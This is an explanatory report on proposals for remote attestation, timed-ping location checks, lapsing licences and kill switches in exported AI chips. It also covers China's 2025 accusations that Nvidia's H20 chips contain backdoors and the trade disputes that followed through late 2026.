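# Industry and foreign-government objections to remote reporting and kill switches in AI chips

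## How an AI chip can report on itself, and the first proposals that it should

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and many of the most powerful are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts their export, especially to China, and American officials want to know whether anyone has moved or altered a chip after its sale. Each chip, or software on the computer that houses it, could report regularly to someone outside the owner's premises. Nvidia, American trade bodies and Chinese authorities have all raised objections. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* surveys these objections, which range from the cost of such schemes to the loss of foreign customers' trust. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill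 switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Yet on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require foreign cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs to run its own monitoring software to combat smuggling, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia can hold both positions if monitoring a chip is separate from controlling it, and much of the argument is about how separate they are.

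Export controls work mainly at the moment of sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs them, relies on exporters to check buyers against a list of barred organisations, and a new shell company won't be on it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered the chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited before the chips were shipped out would have found them all in place,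 but daily reports from the chips would have stopped, or begun to arrive from too far away, soon after they left.

### One check-in, step by step

Most of these schemes use remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant party what it is and what software it is running. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a May 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, compares this to the way mobile networks check phones. When a phone registers, it transmits its unique identity number, and the network refuses service if that number is on a blocklist. An AI chip instead holds a private key, which is harder to copy than a phone's identity number, and uses it to make digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key.

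According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential computing, a check-in on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the widely used H100, works roughly as follows.

1. The verifier, meaning whoever is going to check the report, sends the chip a nonce: a fresh random number for this one check.
2. The chip gathers measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip itself) and its configuration. A measurement is typically a hash, a short string that comes out quite different if even one bit of the firmware changes.
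3. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key. It generates this key when it starts up, and vouches for it with a deeper key, the device identity key, which Nvidia sets in the hardware at manufacture.
4. The chip sends back the report with the certificates that tie both keys to Nvidia. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce.
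5. The verifier reads which driver and firmware versions the chip is running, fetches the reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions, and compares.

Intel's *GPU attestation*, the documentation for a service that Intel runs alongside Nvidia's, calls the reference values "golden measurements". According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the process produces a set of findings with a single overall result, true or false.

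The nonce prevents replays. Without it, an owner could record one good report, ship the chip abroad and resend the recording for years. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that keeps checking rented machines for as long as they are in service, and whose verifiers reject any report that lacks the nonce they have just sent.

These steps don't require a particular verifier. Nvidia runs one as a cloud service, which its *Introduction* to the service recommends as a way to avoid running one's own. An owner, a government or a hired auditor could send the random number just as well, though they would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

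Nvidia built this system for companies that rent GPUs in someone else's data centre, not for export-control offices. Such a customer wants evidence that the machine is genuine and unmodified before sending it confidential data. The report therefore covers identity and firmware, but *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish where the machine physically is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered sources, because the system is proprietary and lacks public specifications. A foreign owner who wants to know what else a report might contain faces the same difficulty.

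### Wrong reports and missing ones

A report can fail in several ways. A signature that does not trace back to Nvidia suggests that the chip is counterfeit or that another machine is answering in its place. A stale nonce suggests that an old report is being replayed. Measurements that differ from the reference values suggest that someone has changed the firmware, but a botched update could produce the same mismatch. A sensible verifier would therefore ask the owner and test again before drawing conclusions.

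A good report does not rule out tampering that leaves the firmware unchanged. CNAS notes that Nvidia has placed "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threats that Hopper's protections cover. In the worst case, Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, an adversary with physical access could extract a chip's keys. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then send perfect reports on behalf of a GPU at work in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each GPU by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would have to work on the thousands of chips that exporters ship.

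A missing report is harder to interpret than a wrong one. IAPS says regulators should treat chips as suspicious if they never report or stop reporting, but this can also happen because a technician has unplugged a rack, a network link has failed, or the owner keeps the machines off the internet for security. The number of chips involved helps distinguish innocent causes from smuggling. If one GPU out of 10,000 stops reporting, it is probably broken, but if a whole shipment stops on the same afternoon, that warrants at least a phone call. IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company for much the same reason. The interval between reports also matters, because a smuggler who leaves just after a monthly report has a month before the next one is due.

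So a missed check-in is a reason to send an inspector. How useful it is depends on conditions outside the chip, namely whether inspectors are available and whether the owner has to let them in.

### Timing the reply

Attestation can establish which chip is answering, and the verifier can learn something about the chip's location by timing the answer. This idea predates concern about AI chips. Schneier (2016), in *Determining Physical Location on the Internet*, drew attention to a research scheme that used delays to check whether a device was inside a claimed area. Its intended uses included online gambling, fraud prevention and media licensing.

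Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a server at a known place, usually called a landmark, sends the random number and receives the signed reply after *R* milliseconds. The signal had time to cover at most 200 × *R* km, and it had to go out and come back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ (200 × *R*) / 2 = 100 × *R* km.

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. This calculation counts the time spent computing the chip's signature and waiting in router queues as travel time, so each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the radius.

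An owner can enlarge the radius by delaying the chip's reply, but cannot shrink it below the true distance. The reply has to contain a signature over a number that the chip could not have known in advance, so the chip cannot answer early, and no signal travels faster than light.

This suits export control, where the verifier only needs to know whether the chip could be in China. IAPS works through two cases using measured ping times and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in central Tokyo replies with a one-way time of 4.665 ms, which gives a radius of 933 km around Osaka and makes China implausible. If the Japanese buyer has secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms and the radius is 4,848 km, which takes in much of China. The second result fails to rule out China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is there. A smuggler can't pass the test by delaying the reply.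 However, an honest owner with a bad connection would fail it too.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of compulsory location checks, states that attackers can add delay but not reduce it. That is right for the hard limit above, but IAPS adds some qualifications. Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, but radio and laser links can approach 300, so an owner with such a link could beat the fibre limit by up to half. A verifier could guard against this by using 300 in all its calculations. In the Tokyo example, however, this would expand the radius to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, and the honest chip would no longer pass the check. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that such failures might occur in more than half of all cases.

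IAPS also worries about dark fibre, private cable that an owner can lease to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. A chip on a private line looks nearer than a typical chip at the same distance, which can mislead schemes that estimate position from typical internet delays. The hard limit still holds, because light travels no faster in a private cable.

More ambitious schemes, which combine several landmarks to estimate a chip's position, are easier to fool. An owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to only some landmarks, and IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which attackers moved it by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Every version has trouble near borders. The Polish city of Gdańsk is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a distance that adds only one millisecond to the round-trip time.

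The equipment is cheap compared with the chip trade. IAPS guessed in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, and that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

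### From watching to switching off

The same signed report can be used in very different arrangements. They differ in who receives the report, whether the chip's owner may decline to send it, and what happens to the chip if it does not arrive. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Rung | Arrangement | Who sees the reports | What an outsider can do to a running chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
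| 1 | Owner-only monitoring | The owner | Nothing |
| 2 | Voluntary reports to the maker | The maker, for as long as the owner agrees | Nothing |
| 3 | Compulsory reports to the maker | The maker | Nothing |
| 4 | Compulsory reports available to a government | The maker and a government, or a government alone | Nothing |
| 5 | A licence that lapses without renewal | Whoever issues the licence, if it asks for reports | Let it stop, by withholding the next licence |
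| 6 | A remote off-switch | Whoever holds the switch | Stop it at once |

Rungs 1 to 4 only observe the chip, so an owner on rung 4 who fails to report may face an inspector, a refused order or a prosecution while the chip keeps computing. Rungs 5 and 6 control the chip, and the penalty is applied through the chip itself. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025 that would require location checks on exported chips, rely on this distinction. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch.

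A contract or a statute can be enough to move from rung 2 to rung 3, with no change to the software. The step from observing to controlling is technical, but it can be small. CNAS explains in a note that either the server or the chip can time the round trip of a ping. If the server times it, the chip only has to sign a number. If the chip times it, the chip could slow itself down automatically whenever it fails to prove that it is outside a forbidden region. The second design needs much stronger protection against tampering, because it gives the owner a reason to attack the chip's clock.

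Rungs 5 and 6 are more alike than their names suggest. The CNAS working paper says that a lapsing licence "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and says it does not advocate one. The issuer cannot revoke a licence already in the chip, but how much this protects the owner depends on the licence's length. An owner with a year left is in a strong position, while one with a week-long licence will have to shut down the data centre within seven days if the issuer does not renew it.

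A chip can also change rungs after its sale, because its behaviour depends on firmware and it accepts new firmware if the maker has signed it. An owner who agrees to rung 2 may reasonably ask what prevents a later update from installing rung 5. That question has some force because several of the early proposals relied on such updates.

### What researchers proposed before May 2025

When BIS tightened the controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for ideas on hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities. It suggested that chips with such limits built in might be exempt from the restrictions, and most of the early proposals adopted some version of that exchange.

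Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published the fullest early statement in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. They proposed that every high-performance data-centre chip carry a hardened security module, which would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. They also proposed "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, such as how much computation a training run used. Verification is on rung 4 where the law requires such claims. The operating licence is on rung 5, and they recommended it both for users who refuse a legally required check and for chips acquired in breach of an export agreement. Forced updates are also a kind of control, since users would have to install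 them to keep the chip running.

*Secure, Governable Chips* anticipated the suspicion, stating that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. It argued that broad export bans were a greater danger to American sales, because they could alienate partner countries and push buyers towards supply chains without American firms, a process it called "de-Americanization". Chips with built-in limits would allow narrower bans. To win manufacturers' support, the paper suggested that the Commerce Department promise access to markets in return for security features, which could extend to a softer policy towards lower-risk customers in China. It acknowledged that existing chips were not ready, since commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that closing the gap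 would take 18 months to four years. In the meantime, it favoured chips that show visible traces of tampering, combined with occasional inspections.

In February 2024 three Cambridge University institutes, with OpenAI and the GovAI research community, also called for tags on chips and a global registry of their locations, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024). A registry records only where chips should be, so it is useful for monitoring only if someone can compare it with reports of where they are.

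*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, April 2024) gives the most detailed design for a lapsing licence. The CNAS report and a RAND Corporation report of the same month had already described the idea, called offline licensing, and Petrie worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts up, it checks for a valid licence that it has not yet used. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and begins counting down the cycles. At zero it halts and checks for another licence, and if there is none it does not compute.

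Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Licences might have to last longer in practice, because the chip must record used ones in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie guessed that current chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100, a working life of five years would need licences of about 18 days each. The regulator would then have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop, or longer if the owner had saved up licences. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposed that owners prove by attestation that they had used their old licences before receiving new ones, so the scheme would involve regular reports as well as control.

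"Offline" means that the chip needs no connection to the regulator. Its owner can request licences by email and carry them to a machine that has never been connected to the internet. Petrie expected owners to find this tolerable, and probably preferable to "a more invasive mechanism that gives regulators remote access". Chipmakers' incentive would be export access. Owners of chips already in use might face a legal order to update or, failing that, might lose their favourable treatment in future export applications, and perhaps their warranty. Petrie thought the regulator, not the chipmaker, should decide on licences, since a chipmaker might approve them too readily to avoid bad publicity. He also suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence, though this would reassure a foreign buyer only if the buyer trusted at least one of them.

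Nvidia had already used software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips in 2021. Petrie judged that a licence would probably be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year. He conceded that a firmware-only design would remain open to physical attack, but argued that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

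The IAPS location paper followed in May 2024 and asked for much less. Its core proposal was timed pings, which belong on rung 4 if the results go to a regulator, or on rung 3 if the chipmaker does the checking. Brass and Aarne left that choice open. They expected the method to be acceptable because it was unintrusive. The mechanism "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", they wrote, and would instead let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. That describes the cryptography fairly, since a timed signature contains no customer data and gives only a coarse radius, but it fits the owner's position less well once the claim is compulsory. The paper also says that a regulator might later respond to chips that fail the test with measures such as "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify. A reader in Beijing or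 Riyadh could take that passage as a plan to start on rung 4 and move up.

In July 2024 the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), posted on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, went further than any of these. It proposed a compliance processor on each device that would check computations against rules, such as limits on their type and size. The design was meant to prevent anyone from bypassing the check without permanently destroying the device. Such a chip might never send a report to anyone, so it doesn't fit neatly on the ladder, but it affects the owner in much the same way as the controls on rungs 5 and 6.

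The second CNAS paper, which Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri wrote in December 2024, was more cautious than the first. They separated measures the government could adopt at once, such as country-level location checks, from those that needed more research, such as lapsing licences. As a warning, they cited the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let government officials read private data. Their commercial argument was that a chip with secure location verification would enjoy a presumption of approval for export to places such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, while a chip without it would face a presumption of denial.

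That offer should appeal to a buyer who would otherwise get nothing, but the paper notes that exports to those two countries already had a presumption of approval, so a buyer there would keep the access it had and take on a new duty to report. The paper replies that if nothing changed, smuggling would bring harsher rules to such countries anyway. That is a reasonable forecast, though it asks the buyer to accept a certain burden now to avoid a possible one later. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from early 2025, attached specific numbers to the same trade. It would have lowered the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries could obtain under a small-order exemption, then restored the original limit of 1,700 if the additional chips carried a new "High Security" certificate. A chip could earn the certificate with features such as location verification or offline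 licensing.

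## China's regulator questions the H20, July 2025 and after

American researchers wrote these proposals for American officials, but Chinese officials could read them too, and by the summer of 2025 they were confronting Nvidia with the idea. Their questions concerned the H20, a Hopper-generation chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. Washington restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The Trump administration reversed the decision in July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced the change during a visit to Beijing, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

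About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of the CAC's statement. The CAC wanted Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China, and to submit supporting documents. A vulnerability is a flaw that may be unintentional, while a backdoor is a way into the chip that its owner doesn't control and may not know about. Many English-language reports mentioned only the backdoors.

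The CAC cited three laws that let officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, and then require it to remove the risk. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to risks in a network, Article 44 of the Data Security Law to risks in data processing, and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law to risks in the handling of personal information. Article 56 doesn't quite fit Nvidia, because it covers network operators, and the operator of an H20 is normally the Chinese company that bought it.

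A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs explains. Even if the CAC had found that Nvidia had failed to fix a security defect, the Cybersecurity Law at the time capped the fine at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure" (mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises) then had to drop Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too. But a public accusation does not always lead to a review. A Chinese cybersecurity association called for a review of Intel in 2024, and the government had taken no substantial action by the time it summoned Nvidia.

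### The evidence for a backdoor

The CAC said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

The first ground is on the public record. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and a week before the summons the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) connects the summons to both. The word "existing" was awkward for Nvidia because it meant the US government thought some of the necessary features were already there.

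The second ground is much harder to check, because the CAC named neither the experts nor any publication. The closest match is a May 2025 Reuters report about a bill planned by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts consulted by Reuters agreed. He also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which would explain the CAC's mention of shutdown. The match is an inference from the wording, and the CAC may have meant someone else.

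The 2024 research papers are the other obvious candidates, but they support only half of the claim, because timed pings were close to practical while remote control was further off. The earliest date in the CNAS estimate for hardening chips' security features was the month of the summons, and Petrie had proposed a lapsing licence that Nvidia had yet to build.

The accusation changed as outlets repeated it. In the Geopolitechs translation, the technologies are mature, which doesn't imply that any particular product contains them. TRT World, relying on Reuters, wrote that Nvidia's chips "have" them. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) went further, reporting that the CAC had said the H20 had a backdoor because of tracking and shutdown technologies "built into the chip". A week after the summons, Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) described China as accusing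 Nvidia of inserting a backdoor. Chinese state media were sometimes more careful in English. The CAC had said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light, but CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) called the risks "alleged".

The Chinese specialists interviewed by the state-run China Daily also spoke conditionally. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that putting tracking functions on chips was technically viable and that Nvidia would suffer badly if it did so. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said that a backdoor would be a "self-dug grave" for Nvidia if one existed. Both remarks, republished in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), support the claim that engineers could build such a feature, but not that Nvidia had put one in the H20.

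The CAC appears never to have published any technical proof, such as test results, suspicious firmware or a description of how the backdoor would work. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor for this reason, according to a press quotation that a reader posted under Schneier's note. The regulator may have reasons to keep its findings secret, so its silence does not show that it found nothing, but outsiders have no grounds for treating the H20 backdoor as a fact.

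Other readers of the same post, most of them pseudonymous, discussed whether a shutdown could work. One pointed out that a GPU sits inside a computer and does not handle its own networking, so a data centre that blocks outside connections would also block a shutdown command. A designer could get round this by making the chip stop unless it keeps receiving a signal, which is essentially the lapsing licence described earlier. However, an owner who disconnected the machine would notice when it stopped, unless the designer had set a delay of years. A trigger could also be hidden in the data the chip processes, and it would pass through a firewall with the rest of that data. A Chinese laboratory could therefore rule out the crudest designs by running an H20 offline for a few months, but would have much more trouble ruling out the subtle ones.

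On the day of the summons, Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips contain no backdoor that would let outsiders access or control them remotely, Tang reports. It gave Chinese newspapers much the same answer and published a longer defence on 5 August. Any submission it made to the CAC is not public.

In its short reply, Nvidia denied remote access and remote control. It did not deny that the H20 can identify itself to a distant verifier, as other Hopper chips can. A timed ping arguably involves neither access nor control, since the outsider learns only a rough distance. Nvidia also did not address future firmware or the other half of the CAC's question, accidental vulnerabilities. The reply may have been entirely truthful, but it did not address whether Nvidia could add such a feature later if Washington told it to, which is what a Chinese buyer would most like to know.

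### Telemetry under Chinese data law

If an H20 in Shanghai sent a daily report to a server in the United States, the legality of the transfer would depend on what the report contained, who owned the chip and who received the data. The article numbers below are those in force at the time of the summons; China has since amended the Cybersecurity Law.

The Personal Information Protection Law probably matters least. Article 4 defines personal information as information about identified or identifiable people, and a GPU's serial number, temperature and firmware version do not normally identify anyone. An administrator's name or login details would. To send those abroad, the owner would need to use one of the routes in Article 38, such as a standard contract with the foreign recipient or an official security assessment.

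The Data Security Law is broader, because it covers any recorded information, but it does not stop most data from leaving the country. The restrictions in Article 31 apply to "important data", roughly meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, a company need not seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that its data is important. An ordinary internet company could probably send GPU temperatures abroad without seeking approval. But officials could at any time classify more sensitive records as important, such as a daily count of the accelerators at a defence institute.

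Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires operators of critical information infrastructure to keep personal information and important data in mainland China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Article 22 bars suppliers such as Nvidia from installing malicious programs. If a supplier's product collects user information, the supplier must tell users and obtain their consent. A secret tracking function would be hard to reconcile with Article 22, but a monitoring program that the owner knowingly installs could comply.

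Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the most serious obstacle to export-control monitoring. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A Chinese owner who reported directly to BIS would probably break it, even if the report contained only a serial number and a rough location. It is less clear whether an owner would break it by reporting to Nvidia, which then passed the report on, because the owner would have given the data to a company, but perhaps knowing that it would reach an enforcement agency.

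In mainland China, the law poses little difficulty for monitoring if the data stays with the chip's owner, and it leaves room for ordinary commercial buyers to report voluntarily to the maker. Compulsory reports to the US government would need Beijing's consent. Redesigning the chip cannot remove that requirement, because it depends on who receives the reports.

### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025 state media took up the CAC's question. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*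 (2025) reports that the account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it. Energy efficiency is unrelated to backdoors, so its inclusion suggests that the account wanted to discourage purchases for whatever reasons it could find.

Nvidia could not easily have supplied the proofs that People's Daily demanded. It could let inspectors read the firmware, and owners could then use attestation to check that their chips run the approved version. This would give some assurance about the current firmware, but it would not prove that the silicon has no hidden circuit or that the next signed update will be harmless.

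Official guidance accompanied the press campaign. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies in the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20. The notices discouraged it most strongly for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. This is what one would expect if officials were worried about spying or sabotage, although the report relies on unnamed sources.

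A day later, Reuters published the best evidence so far that the United States was covertly tracking AI hardware. It reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought were likely to end up in China illegally. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in at least one case some were inside the servers.

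These devices were separate from the chips. A tracker in a box has its own power supply and radio, and it follows a shipment only until someone finds it or the battery runs out, whereas check-ins could continue for the chip's whole working life. The report also did not concern H20s on their way to lawful Chinese customers. It therefore does nothing to prove the CAC's allegation, but it makes the underlying suspicion more reasonable, because a Chinese security official could now point to a case in which American agents had secretly put tracking equipment inside a server.

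The restrictions soon spread beyond the H20 and government users. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips, which excluded even foreign suppliers the CAC had never accused of anything.

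Meanwhile, President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip much more powerful than the H20, and in January 2026 the United States began to review export applications for it individually. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import a first batch. The clearance is hard to reconcile with a belief that Hopper chips contain an American off-switch. The H200 comes from the same company and generation as the H20, so a cautious regulator who believed one had a backdoor would want to examine the other closely before allowing it in.

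H200 sales to China remained restricted after the clearance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. According to the article, Beijing aimed to reduce China's dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power.

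On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt, which CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also reports. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it the next day, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied only that China had already set out its position on American chips, according to *英偉達將不再向中國提供H200芯片？* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po.

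### The official response to compulsory location checks

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its monitoring software at GPU-rental companies outside the United States. Chinese officials do not appear to have used the announcement to repeat their 2025 warnings by 5 December.

*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026), a technology outlet's report carried by the news portal Phoenix, described the new requirement in some detail the day after the announcement. It said the software should not be thought of as a GPS locator built into the GPU or as a remote shutdown system, and that Nvidia had not given a starting date or explained whether the rule would cover all equipment already in use. The report describes the technology more carefully than Yuyuan Tantian did in 2025, but it comes from a private outlet and does not indicate the government's view.

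The nearest thing to an official response came on 4 December, when Guo took a question about Huang's testimony on chip smuggling to a US Senate committee. He said that China opposed turning economic, trade and technological matters into political and security ones, according to Jawa Pos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026). The report contains no comment from him on location checks.

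The silence may have an innocent explanation, since only five days had passed and the software will run on machines outside mainland China, where the CAC has less authority. However, Chinese companies rent such machines, and their government had defended that access less than two weeks before the announcement. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Officials had thus objected quickly when Chinese customers stood to lose access to foreign data centres, but had not yet objected to Nvidia's plan to monitor the chips inside them.

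### Security fear or bargaining position

On one reading of this history, Beijing sincerely fears American chips. On 21 July 2025, before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in key confidential posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs. The August notices followed the same priorities. American politicians were openly asking for tracking functions, and American agents were already hiding trackers in servers. A government does not need proof of a backdoor to keep a foreign chip out of its ministries, and the United States restricted Huawei's network equipment on much the same reasoning.

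The other reading is that the accusation was useful, whether or not anyone believed it. It gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which Xiang predicted within a day of the summons. It also gave Beijing something to withhold in trade talks. Wounded pride may have played a part as well. Geopolitechs describes a surge of Chinese scepticism after Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could help contain Huawei's growth. Those remarks would have given Beijing grounds to discourage the H20 even if it trusted the chip.

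The two readings predict different behaviour on several points.

| Point of comparison | If Beijing mainly fears the chips | If Beijing mainly wants leverage | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up to the summons | Tests, then a ruling or an all-clear | A question left open for as long as it is useful | No known public finding |
| Which buyers face limits | Government and security users above all | Any buyer that Chinese chipmakers could supply | Strongest warnings for government work, then limits on internet companies too |
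| How many chips may enter | None for sensitive work, few limits elsewhere | A ration that varies with talks and domestic supply | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |
| Reaction to new US limits | Indifference or relief | Protest | Protest and a threat of countermeasures |

Most of this favours the second reading, especially the rationing. If a chip can spy on its owner, 10,000 of them in a large internet company are already a problem. But officials who thought the H200 safe for commercial use would have no security reason to leave 600,000 in a warehouse.

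China's protests in November 2026 also show that security fears about Nvidia's chips weren't guiding its trade policy. On 3 November a journalist asked a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about a report that Nvidia was making some data-centre partners reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese companies, and she called for fair and non-discriminatory cooperation (每经网 [National Business Daily], *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道*, 2026). Ten days later, asked about American moves against Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad, she said that China opposed the abuse of export controls (孟, *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*, 2026). The commerce ministry's threat came days before a summit between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). In these statements, China treats access to Nvidia's chips as valuable and as something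 it is entitled to. They do not prove that the fears were false, since a government can want a product for commercial companies and distrust it in its own offices.

Chinese buyers do not seem to share this fear much. Reports in November 2026 claimed that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for defence research, had bought several H200s despite US controls. Mao said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If the reports are right, the university wanted the chips even though it had more reason than most buyers to worry about American backdoors. It may have intended to run them offline, which would defeat both a location check and a simple shutdown command.

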